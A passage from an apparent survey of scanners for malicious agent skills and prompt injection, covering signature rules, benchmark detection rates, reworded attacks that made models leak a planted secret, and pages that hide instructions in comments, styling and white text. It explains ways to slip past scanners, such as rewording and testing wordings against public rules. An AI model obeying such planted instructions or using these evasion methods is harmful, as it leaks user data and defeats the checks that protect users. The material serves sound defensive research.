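Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, measured how much a scanner can find in a skill without running it. Their program reads the instructions and any scripts in five stages:

1. Pattern density counts dangerous keywords and code constructs relative to the length of the text, using more than 50 patterns.
2. Statistical anomaly compares entropy, compressibility and other measures of randomness with their usual values in harmless skills.
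3. Dataflow taint analysis follows data from a source, through a transformation, to a destination.
4. Import anomaly looks for unusual combinations of software libraries, such as one for web requests alongside one for base64.
5. Capability mismatch compares the skill's declared purpose with what its code can do.

The program adds the results into a score from 0 to 100 and flags a skill at 25 or above. Dataflow analysis can contribute up to 30 points, the most of any stage, because complete chains are rare in harmless code. Statistical anomaly can contribute at most 20, so a photograph or a key alone cannot make a skill reach the threshold. The program adds 5 or 10 points if several stages agree, but it leaves statistical anomaly out of that count because the same text often triggers both it and pattern density.

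In the researchers' example of a chain, a script reads a credentials file, encodes the contents in base64 and sends them to a web address. This resembles GuardDog's rule, but the encoding disguises stolen data being sent out, whereas a decode-and-execute payload decodes incoming code and runs it.

### How many attacks SkillsMetric found

Chen and colleagues tested the program on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 attacks of 16 types. They built the attacks themselves, making 199 by inserting malicious content into real skills, writing 50 from scratch, and adding 17 aimed at particular types such as social engineering. *MalSkillBench* (2026), by contrast, also includes 703 malicious skills from public repositories.

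| Attack type | Attacks | Detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 28 | 26 | 92.9% |
| Code hidden in another file, such as an image | 28 | 26 | 92.9% |
| Code hidden by RSA encryption | 28 | 25 | 89.3% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 13 | 44.8% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 5 | 41.7% |
| Remote script | 29 | 8 | 27.6% |
| Destruction of files on the host | 11 | 0 | 0% |

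The low figure for encoded payloads fits the design of the third stage. An unencoded data-theft script shows both the credentials it reads and the address it contacts. Encoding the whole script hides both, so the scanner has to rely on weaker signs. Heavier obfuscation such as RSA encryption did not have the same effect, probably because it leaves more unusual traces than base64, which legitimate skills also use.

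Detection was even worse for remote scripts, as expected, because the harmful part is somewhere else. The prompt injections that the program caught contained blocks of code, which triggered the pattern stage. The program had nothing to measure in plain language alone. It missed the file-destroying attacks because they used the same standard functions as ordinary clean-up scripts.

These percentages come from small samples. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 28 to 62 percent for encoded payloads (13 of 29 detected) and about 19 to 68 percent for prompt injection (5 of 12), so the data don't show which is harder to detect. The gap between data exfiltration and encoded payloads is large enough to be clear despite this uncertainty, at least for attacks like the ones the researchers built. They acknowledge that a determined attacker might disguise a skill better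 than they did.

The paper also reports two very different figures for precision. In a single run at the threshold of 25, precision was 63.4 percent and recall 62.4 percent, meaning 166 attacks were caught and about 96 harmless skills were wrongly flagged. In five-fold cross-validation, where researchers divide the data into five parts and test on each in turn, precision rose to 89.4 percent while recall barely changed, which would mean about 20 false alarms. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The lower figure is the safer guide because it comes from the threshold they recommend for use.

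They then ran the program on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, without the accompanying scripts, and it flagged 2,414 (1.75 percent). The researchers treat this percentage as a lower bound on risky content because malicious code usually sits in the scripts. It is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious, because the highest scorers were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and kits for testing a network's defences.

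The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out malicious skills in an isolated container. Claude detected a threat in 63.2 percent of the encoded payloads and 52.6 percent of the remote scripts, both higher than the scanner's rates. It did worse than the scanner on code hidden in other files, at 55.6 percent. Gemini detected only 20.7 percent of the encoded payloads and 10.3 percent of the remote scripts.

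Recognizing the attack did not always stop it. The researchers counted a model as aware if its output included words such as "malicious" or "warning", even if it still ran part of the skill. So they also planted a canary, a fake secret whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. Claude leaked it in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini in 12 of 236. The two models faced different sets of attacks, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

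## How signatures work and what they catch

The first of SkillsMetric's five stages checks a skill against more than 50 patterns. Each pattern is a signature, a fixed rule that flags any content matching it. Many scanners use only signatures.

### From a match to a verdict

Suppose a scanner has a rule that matches when "teapot" or "teapots" appears within five words of "lighthouse". Before searching, the scanner converts the text to a standard form, for example by making every letter lower case. The rule matches the sentence "Carry both teapots to the old lighthouse" but not a novel that mentions a teapot only in its first chapter and a lighthouse only in its last.

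This harmless rule combines three techniques. "Lighthouse" is a keyword, which the scanner compares with the text letter by letter. `teapots?` is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. It matches "teapot" and "teapots" because the question mark makes the letter before it optional. The five-word limit is a proximity condition, which reduces false alarms because many texts contain both words but few have them close together.

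Scanners usually give each rule a weight and add up the weights of the rules that match, so one match seldom decides the outcome. If the teapot rule is worth 50 points, and the scanner flags a text for review at 30 points and blocks it at 70, the sentence above goes to a reviewer. If the sentence also matched a 20-point rule, the scanner would block it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds an intermediate option, in which the scanner replaces the matching words with a neutral placeholder and lets the rest through.

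*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how six real scanners reach their verdicts. One of them, skillscan-security, has rules for known phrases, for suspicious words that occur together, and for chains of actions such as reading a secret and contacting the network. Each match has a severity and a confidence score. Under the strict policy the researchers used, the scanner ignores matches with a confidence below 0.75. It blocks a skill if the remaining matches add up to 70 or if one of them belongs to a rule that blocks by itself.

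Weights are hard to set. The skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3 percent of the malicious skills in the study and 29.3 percent of the harmless ones. The rule has only medium severity, so the scanner let through a skill that it had correctly flagged for uploading customer data. A higher severity would have stopped that skill but also blocked nearly three in ten harmless ones.

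### The debt to antivirus software

Antivirus programs have long compared files with a database of known malware. The strictest comparison uses a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single character changes the hash.

The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February that ClawHub, the skill marketplace of the open-source agent project OpenClaw, uses this method. ClawHub computes a hash for each new skill package and looks it up in VirusTotal, a Google service that collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines. If VirusTotal does not know the package, ClawHub uploads it for a full scan, which includes a review by a language model. ClawHub blocks downloads of any skill labeled malicious and repeats the scan daily.

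A hash can identify only an exact copy, so malware analysts also write rules, often in the YARA format, to match fragments that many variants share. According to *GenTI* (2026), a YARA rule has one section that lists the strings to search for, which may be text, raw bytes or regular expressions, and another that defines which combinations count as a match. A third section documents the threat.

Anyone can publish a YARA rule, and *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) warns that even widely shared ones may contain errors or be too broad. The study tested rules both on malware and on files from fresh Windows installations and popular programs, where every match is a false alarm.

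Scanners for planted instructions apply the same method to sentences. For example, the rule engine in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) has 93 regular expressions in seven categories, 11 of them for data exfiltration. But sentences are harder to match than malware, because an instruction can use any wording the agent understands, while a malicious program has to contain code that works. When OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal scans, it warned that a harmful instruction in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature".

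### The case for signatures

The first filter in a system has to examine everything that comes in. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) argues that this filter should be fast, give the same answer every time, be open to inspection, and be immune to instructions in the text it examines. Signatures meet all four requirements. They are immune to instructions because a regular expression only matches patterns, whereas a language model acting as a judge might obey the attacker's text.

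Yang and colleagues found that ClawHub's own rule engine took 0.05 seconds per skill, while the cheapest scanner with a language model took 69 seconds and cost $0.0004 per skill. The most expensive cost $0.55 per skill. Scanning the 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub, one after another, would take the rule engine about 71 minutes and the cheapest model-based scanner about 68 days. It would cost about $34 with the cheapest scanner and $47,000 with the most expensive. Money is therefore a weak argument against the cheaper models, but time is a stronger one, particularly for an agent that has to wait for each web page to be scanned.

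Signatures also give verdicts that people can check. A scanner can report which rule matched and on which words, so a skill's author can contest the result and the scanner's maintainer can correct the rule. The scanner also gives the same text the same verdict until someone changes the rules. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues ran Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard three times on one collection of skills, the scanner, which uses a language model, changed its verdict for 64.3 percent of them. Cisco's model-assisted scanner changed its verdict for 1.2 to 16.3 percent of skills, depending on the collection.

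Carefully written signatures raise few false alarms. Corll tested 75 hand-written patterns, covering ten categories of attack, on 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts. The patterns took less than a millisecond per text and reached 99.2 percent precision, but their recall was only 14.1 percent, which means they detected about 35 attacks and missed about 213. These precision and recall figures don't quite fit together, because with 35 correct detections, a single false alarm would lower precision to 97.2 percent. Corll does not give the number of false alarms, but it must have been very small.

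Recall can be far higher when attacks resemble those the rules target. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the regular expressions of a free detector called prompt-shield on several public collections. They caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in one collection, where most attackers used direct commands that the rules targeted, but only 1 of 60 in another, which consisted largely of reworded attacks. On three academic benchmarks, the same rules detected about 99 percent of data-theft attacks but only about 37 percent of subtler indirect injections. The data-theft attacks contained distinctive material such as account identifiers and outside addresses, so the 99 percent figure applies to attacks built from templates with such features, not to data theft in general.

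### When signatures raise many false alarms

The same prompt-shield rules flagged only 3 of 339 harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. In a different collection, they flagged 56 of 176 harmless requests to agents, or 31.8 percent. Munirathinam attributes those false matches to requests that combine action verbs with administrative terms.

Skills are especially likely to cause false alarms because many are long technical documents about passwords, servers and installation. *SkillGate* (2026) tested two rule-based scanners on 1,500 harmless skills. Even at the settings that best balanced precision and recall, one flagged 17.4 percent of them and the other 50.4 percent. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), YARA rules produced an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. The medians were almost equal, at 55.0 and 54.5, so the number of alerts was of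 very little use for telling malicious skills from harmless ones.

Some of these errors occur because a rule matches harmless text that resembles an attack. Yang and colleagues found rules that matched "system" or "policy" in text unrelated to an attack. Another rule matched an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as if it were a command to run text as code. A maintainer can fix such errors by narrowing the rule. A rule that correctly detects access to a password is harder to fix, because many legitimate skills need a password to log in to their own service.

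Narrow rules that match whole phrases cause few false alarms but miss most attacks. Broad rules that match single actions catch more attacks but also flag much ordinary software. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three scanners on collections of skills set aside for testing. Cisco's scanner, using only local rules, caught 2.5 percent of malicious skills and flagged 1.1 percent of harmless ones. The rules of NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught no malicious skills and flagged 0.55 percent of harmless ones. SkillFortify caught 25.3 percent of malicious skills but flagged 49.9 percent of harmless ones.

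### How MalSkillBench confirmed its labels

*MalSkillBench*, published in June 2026, compares signature-style scanners with scanners that use language models. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, the researchers generated 3,214, collected 703 from public repositories (the "wild" samples), and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners.

The generated skills cover 108 combinations of how an attack reaches the agent, what it does and where it appears in the skill. Some attacks are in code, some are in plain-language instructions, and some need both. A language model made each skill by combining a harmless skill with an attack pattern from a collection of malicious software packages or known prompt injections.

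A model can easily write an "attack" that does nothing, so the researchers tested every generated skill. They installed each one for a coding agent in an isolated container and gave the agent a request that fitted the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded network connections, file access and the programs that ran. A checking program then compared this record, or the agent's written output, with the signs expected from that attack. A second language model also judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred. A skill entered the collection if either check confirmed at least one expected behaviour. If neither did, the generator received feedback and tried again, up to three times.

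Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5 percent for attacks in code, 91.9 percent for mixed attacks and 75.8 percent for attacks in instructions. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 300 and agreed with every label.

The evidence is stronger for attacks in code than for attacks in instructions. Code attacks leave a record of what the computer did, and a typical confirmed one had seven matching signs. For instruction attacks, the researchers relied mainly on the judging model's assessment of the agent's output. They also counted an attack as confirmed if the agent noticed the planted instruction and refused to follow it. A confirmed label therefore means that the skill contained a recognisable attack, though the attack may not have worked.

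Two security researchers checked the 703 wild samples by reading their code and instructions rather than running them in the sandbox. The harmless skills were ClawHub's most downloaded, and the researchers accepted them as harmless because they were popular and had passed the marketplace's own screening.

### What the scanners caught

The table gives the results for ten products in 12 configurations, ordered by recall. The false positive rates come from the published number of false alarms among the 4,000 harmless skills.

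| Scanner | Method | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 84.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 59.1% | 30.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 78.5% | 9.6% |
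| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 93.2% | 2.1% |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 67.3% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 76.2% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The full version of Sentry's scanner had the highest recall, missing 64 of the 3,944 attacks. But it also wrongly flagged 937 of 4,000 skills, a false positive rate of 23.4 percent, so a marketplace that blocked everything it flagged would lose almost a quarter of its most popular skills.

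The researchers tested two products with and without a language model. Adding one raised Sentry's recall from 28.7 to 98.4 percent and Cisco's from 35.6 to 92.7 percent. False alarms rose too, nearly fourfold for Cisco. SkillScan-Security reached 84.0 percent recall with rules alone, but it also flagged 2,542 harmless skills.

Rules caught attacks in instructions less often than attacks in code. Cisco's rules detected 46.9 percent of the attacks in code and 18.7 percent of those in instructions. With a language model, the figures were 96.5 and 83.1 percent. Sentry's full version caught 97.6 percent of prompt injection attacks, contradicting the paper's abstract, which describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on them. That description better fits AI-Infra-Guard, which caught 99.2 percent of the attacks in code and 74.8 percent of those in instructions.

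The researchers also tried 11 tools made for other purposes. GuardDog, the scanner for software packages, flagged only 49 of the 4,000 harmless skills but caught 15.4 percent of the attacks. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3 percent of the attacks but flagged 3,587 harmless skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, flagged every skill in the collection. Pairing a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector did not help much. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs with the highest recall flagged nearly all the harmless skills. When both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught at most 5 percent of the attacks.

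To learn why rules miss attacks, Yang and colleagues read the reports for 1,935 misses by four rule-based scanners on a set of test collections that included part of MalSkillBench. In 58 percent of the misses, no rule covered the malicious behaviour as written. In another 25 percent, the attack was in plain language that the rules could not capture. In 16 percent, a rule matched the attack, but it scored too low to block.

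### Reused templates and VirusTotal's two recall figures

VirusTotal caught 21.6 percent of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench. It caught about 618 of the 703 skills found in the wild (87.9 percent) but only about 233 of the other 3,241 (7 percent). It would rank among the best scanners in a test that used only wild samples.

The wild samples were much less varied than their number suggests. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703, or 81 percent. In 86.3 percent of the samples, the skill included instructions for the user or the agent to first install another program that it supposedly needed. The researchers classified 609 samples as malware delivery, the kind of attack that antivirus engines look for.

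| Behaviour of the wild skill | Samples | VirusTotal's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Malware delivery | 609 | 99.3% |
| Credential theft | 33 | 9.1% |
| Data exfiltration | 18 | 16.7% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 15 | 6.7% |

VirusTotal caught about 605 of the malware-delivery skills but only about 13 of the 94 others. Its overall recall on wild samples was high because malware delivery made up most of the collection. If the four behaviours in the table counted equally, its recall would be 33 percent.

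Many of the wild samples were also copies. When Yang and colleagues removed skills with identical files, 193 of the 703 remained, of which they judged 148 to be clearly malicious. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates from all 3,944 malicious skills and had 3,430 left. The two teams used somewhat different methods, but their counts suggest that nearly all the duplicates were wild samples. When a signature matches a template, every copy counts as a detection, so a tester who leaves the copies in can report high recall for a scanner that recognises only a few attacks.

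The 87.9 percent figure is still informative because criminals reuse templates, and a user is more likely to meet an attack that someone has published hundreds of times than one that exists only in a laboratory. The security company Koi Security found the same concentration when it audited ClawHub in February 2026, linking 335 of 341 malicious skills to one campaign, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Signatures are a good defence against a campaign like that once somebody has identified it.

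However, the way the researchers found the wild samples probably favoured VirusTotal. They started from public reports of malicious skills and then collected other skills by the same accounts. As a result, a few prolific accounts made up more of the sample, and antivirus companies could have read the same reports and added signatures before the test. The result is therefore little evidence of how many of these skills VirusTotal would have caught on the day they appeared.

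VirusTotal's precision may also be overstated. It raised only four false alarms, but the harmless skills came from ClawHub, a marketplace that uses VirusTotal to screen its skills. ClawHub had probably removed some harmless skills that VirusTotal would have wrongly flagged.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on a larger set of 67,453 ClawHub skills, and VirusTotal again did best on malware. It flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the marketplace had labelled malicious, while SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 14. VirusTotal did better partly because its findings help determine the marketplace's label. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9 percent had a flag from only one of the three.

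ClawHub's own rule engine shows how closely signatures can fit attacks their writers have already seen. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised no false alarms and caught 66 of 886 malicious skills. About 61 of those 66 were among MalSkillBench's 148 wild samples, all of which came from ClawHub. The engine caught none of the 95 malicious skills in a second wild collection.

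## Why rewording defeats signatures

ClawHub's rule engine caught few attacks other than those resembling ones its writers had already seen. The usual explanation is that an attacker can ask for the same thing in new words. The argument has four premises:

1. A signature matches the form of a text, meaning its words and characters.
2. The harm a text does depends on what it leads an agent to do.
3. A writer can request one action in an open-ended number of forms.
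4. The attacker chooses the form and can try again after a failure.

The defender needs signatures that match every text that would make a particular agent do harm, without matching much ordinary writing. The attacker needs only one such harmful text that no signature matches. There are good objections to each of these premises, and they affect how hard that text is to find.

### Form and effect

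Attackers cannot freely change the parts that make an attack work. Malicious code needs functions that read files or contact a server, and GuardDog's taint-tracking rule matches such functions whatever the variables are named. A signature that matches one of these essential parts is much harder to avoid than one that matches a phrase.

This objection is strong for code but weak for plain language, because a request doesn't have to contain any particular word. The closest thing to a required part is the destination for the stolen data, but an attacker can register a new address, and outside addresses also appear in newsletters, leases and installation guides. Attackers can easily leave out distinctive parts, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, and most of the parts they can't remove also appear in harmless texts.

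Whether a sentence does harm depends on its effect, and the same sentence can be an attack during one task and useful advice during another. A filter can still work by matching phrases that correlate with attacks. Few honest writers order an AI to disregard its instructions, for example, so that phrase is good evidence of an attack even though the words alone are harmless. But the correlation holds only while attackers write that way, and the prompt-shield rules that Munirathinam tested caught almost nothing in a collection of mostly reworded attacks.

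### A rewording must still persuade the model

An attacker can word a request in endless ways but needs one that the agent will act on, and those may be much rarer. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) reports an experiment on how much the wording matters.

The researchers gave an agent a fake secret, with a rule against revealing it to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted server. They then asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent took a single step, in which it could either finish the task or post data to an address. Its tools were mock-ups that only recorded what it tried to do. Each trial used two matched pages, one clean and one containing a planted instruction. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the page with the planted instruction.

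GPT-4o never leaked the secret in 200 trials with ten types of overtly worded attack, while GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10 percent of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5 percent. Rahman and Kim then wrote seven new versions of one attack, all aimed at the same leak. On GPT-4o, two versions worked every time, three worked some of the time, and two never worked. One of the two that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o mini.

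Overt requests are also the easiest for signatures to match. A list of well-known phrases would therefore have mostly blocked attacks that GPT-4o already ignored. It would have been more useful for Llama 3.1 8B, which obeyed the most direct type of request in 70 percent of trials.

To separate the idea behind an attack from its exact words, the researchers wrote five paraphrases of each of the two versions that had always worked. They ran every paraphrase ten times on GPT-4o. For one idea, the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker who picked three of those five paraphrases at random would have about a 96 percent chance that at least one worked.

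That 96 percent comes from only five paraphrases. The published averages fit two that always worked, one that worked in six trials of ten, and two that never worked. Three picks could all fail only if they were the last three of these. For the other idea, the best paraphrase worked in 70 percent of trials and the mean was 14 percent, so the remaining four never worked. Three picks would then have a 42 percent chance of including at least one success. The 96 percent figure therefore describes the better of two ideas, both of which the researchers already knew to work on that model.

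Rahman and Kim also invented thirteen new framings, and none succeeded in 130 trials. They put the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval at 2.9 percent, but that counts ten trials of one page as ten different pages. With only thirteen framings, the results are consistent with as many as one new framing in five working. Five of their seven earlier versions had worked on GPT-4o at least sometimes, so writing an effective page may be easier than the zero successes suggest. They did not try an automated search. Still, the experiment shows that many rewordings fail, and an attacker can't count on a model to obey a request just because a scanner has no rule for it.

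### Obeying a request and evading a scanner

Rahman and Kim measured whether models obeyed reworded instructions, but they ran no signature scanner, so their results do not show that any of the successful pages would have passed one. Munirathinam's tests show that rules missed reworded attacks, but not that an agent would have obeyed them. *MalSkillBench* comes closer to covering both, because it ran its generated skills before testing scanners on them, and Cisco's rules still missed most of the attacks in instructions.

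A model could still recognise the reworded pages when that was its only task. Rahman and Kim asked a separate copy of GPT-4o mini to decide whether each page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 cases and none of the clean pages. When the same model was summarising pages as an agent, it had leaked the secret in 62.5 percent of trials with those attacks.

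The detector's prompt named the kinds of behaviour to look for, so the researchers treat its perfect score as an upper bound. A detector with a more general prompt might do worse, and so might this one against a page written to fool both the detector and the agent. But rewording alone did not defeat this detector, though it is enough to defeat a list of phrases.

Another part of the experiment shows the same weakness in a list of forbidden behaviours, which gave no visible protection without a general ban. With the original confidentiality rule, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9 percent of trials across the reworded family. Removing the rule raised the rate only to 38.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A longer rule, which named specific ways of passing on the secret and also banned sharing it "in any form", cut the leaks to 0 in 120 trials. With the named behaviours but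 without the general ban, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 39 of 80 trials.

The researchers also put some of the pages on the public web and asked the ChatGPT product to summarise them. The secret never appeared in its replies in 48 valid trials, although the GPT-4o model available to developers had leaked it every time with some of the same attacks. A different model, stricter instructions or a filter may explain the difference, but the researchers could not tell which. They checked only ChatGPT's replies, so the test did not cover other ways for data to leave.

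### Resistance in the models of late 2026

Newer models resist planted instructions far better than GPT-4o did. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that uses attacks from a contest to break AI models. A single attack succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent.

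Such figures depend heavily on the attacks used. On that benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna. OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection ranked the three in the opposite order. The average attack succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

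Claude Mythos 5's results varied widely between two tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6 percent of the time. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, 29.7 percent of single attempts succeeded when the company switched off its additional safeguards. The figure for Opus 5 in the browser test was 3.7 percent.

With the safeguards on, no attack worked against either model in any of the 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts allowed in each. The safeguards check incoming tool results for planted instructions and separately block dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted that result with OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that developers may never fully solve the problem. Zero in 129 is impressive, but it is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in 2 percent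 of such scenarios, and attackers outside the test may write different attacks.

Both companies reported further progress in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tests built from old attacks have much the same limitation as scanners built from old phrases, and developers have also found that these tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained an automated attacker partly because its latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for the results to reveal much. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

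### Repeated attempts

Low success rates are less comforting if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a chance *m* of getting through, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *m*, so the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *m*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

A detector with 95 percent recall misses 5 percent of attacks. If the agent obeyed everything the detector missed, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *m*, would be 0.05. An attacker would then have a 40 percent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.4 percent chance in 100. If the agent obeyed only 2 percent of the attacks that reached it, *m* would fall to 0.001, and the attacker's chance would be 9.5 percent in 100 attempts and 63 percent in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the detector and the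 agent fail independently. If unfamiliar wording makes both more likely to fail, the true risk is higher.

Independence between attempts is also a strong assumption, and published tests show it can be far from true. In the table, the figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's July card. The figures for two older models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, whose Opus 4.6 figures are for an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

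| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the danger in every row, most of all when the number of attempts is large, probably because some targets are much easier to attack than others. If half of all targets give way to 10 percent of attempts and the other half never give way, the average value of *m* is 5 percent, and the formula predicts 92 percent success after 50 attempts. The true figure can't exceed 50 percent, because half the targets are immune.

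Successful attacks were clustered in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine scenarios.

An attacker can also do better than the formula predicts by dropping wordings that fail. With *m* at 52 percent, the mean for Rahman and Kim's more successful idea, the formula gives 77 percent for two attempts and 89 percent for three. The researchers' figures were 82 and 96 percent because they never picked the same paraphrase twice. Signature rules always give the same result on the same text, so only a new wording counts as another attempt. If the rules are public, an attacker can test wordings against them without the defender seeing any of the failures.

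In Anthropic's tests, the attacker could practise on the scenarios themselves. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. A defender who limits retries and investigates the first blocked attempt can therefore make *k* much smaller.

Many real attackers don't reword at all, as the duplicates among *MalSkillBench*'s wild samples show. Rahman and Kim's results suggest why attackers might reuse a page that works. When they kept the text of a working page and changed one detail, the altered pages still succeeded in 10 of 60 trials, whereas their thirteen new pages never succeeded. A signature can catch every copy that keeps the distinctive part.

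Blocking a known template also forces anyone who copied it to write something new, which may not work on the model. Signatures are therefore worth keeping against mass campaigns, though they offer little protection against an attacker willing to write new text for one valuable target.

### What the impossibility results prove

Two theoretical results, one about computer viruses and the other about the output of language models, show that perfect detection is impossible, but neither explains why signatures in particular do badly.

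In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) proved that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a detector *D* could do this. Somebody could then write a program *P* that runs *D* on itself, does nothing if *D* reports that *P* is a virus, and infects other programs if *D* reports that *P* is harmless. *D* would be wrong about *P* in either case.

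The argument also works for other behaviour. If *P* sends a private file to a stranger instead of infecting programs, the same contradiction shows that no scanner can always predict data theft by reading code. This limit applies directly to the code in a decode-and-execute payload. Cohen (1987) concluded more broadly in *Computer Viruses* that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's proof with a later proof that undetectable viruses exist.

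Cohen's proof shows that every detector makes at least one mistake, but not how many it will make on the programs people actually meet. Defenders can also still choose which kind of mistake to accept. A scanner that blocks every program it can't show to be safe will miss no viruses, but it will block a lot of harmless software. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) notes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and defenders can aim for methods that work well in practice.

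The proof covers every detector that has to predict a program's behaviour, including trained classifiers and language models, so it can't explain a weakness specific to lists of phrases. It also doesn't rely on rewording, since *P* defeats the detector by calling it. Because the proof is about prediction, it doesn't rule out stopping a forbidden action when the program attempts it.

The result about language models is more relevant to planted instructions. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues distinguished syntactic censorship, which judges a text's form, from semantic censorship, which judges its meaning. They argued that no filter can reliably censor a model's output by meaning, because a model that follows instructions well can express a forbidden answer in a form that the recipient can interpret but the filter cannot. They also showed that someone can assemble a forbidden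 result from several permissible answers, so a filter that checks each answer separately can pass all the pieces. They concluded that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and stop expecting better language models to solve it.

The argument in *LLM Censorship* assumes that the person receiving the output knows how to recover its meaning. An attacker waiting for stolen data may well know this, so the argument is a good reason to doubt any filter that tries to recognise a secret in outgoing text. It applies less well to incoming text, because a planted instruction works only if the agent can understand it with the information and tools it has. A detector with the same information and tools could in principle recover the instruction too, and *LLM Censorship* does not show that it must fail. A scanner that only compares the surface text of a page with a list of phrases does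 not try to recover the instruction.

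## Making content readable before it is scanned

Scanners can recover many disguised instructions by normalising content, or converting it to a standard readable form, before looking for attacks. This is necessary because a web page exists in several versions. A person sees the page as a browser displays it, the model usually reads text that the harness has extracted from the page's source code, and the scanner may receive a third version.

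In a small experiment described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. A visitor could see only one, a note addressed to AI. The other five were in a source code comment, a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on a white background, an image's alternative text, and a one-pixel element. The text extractor left out the comment and the alternative text but passed the remaining four instructions, including the visible one, to the model as ordinary text. A visitor would read that the annual subscription cost £52, while the model also read an instruction to say that it was free.

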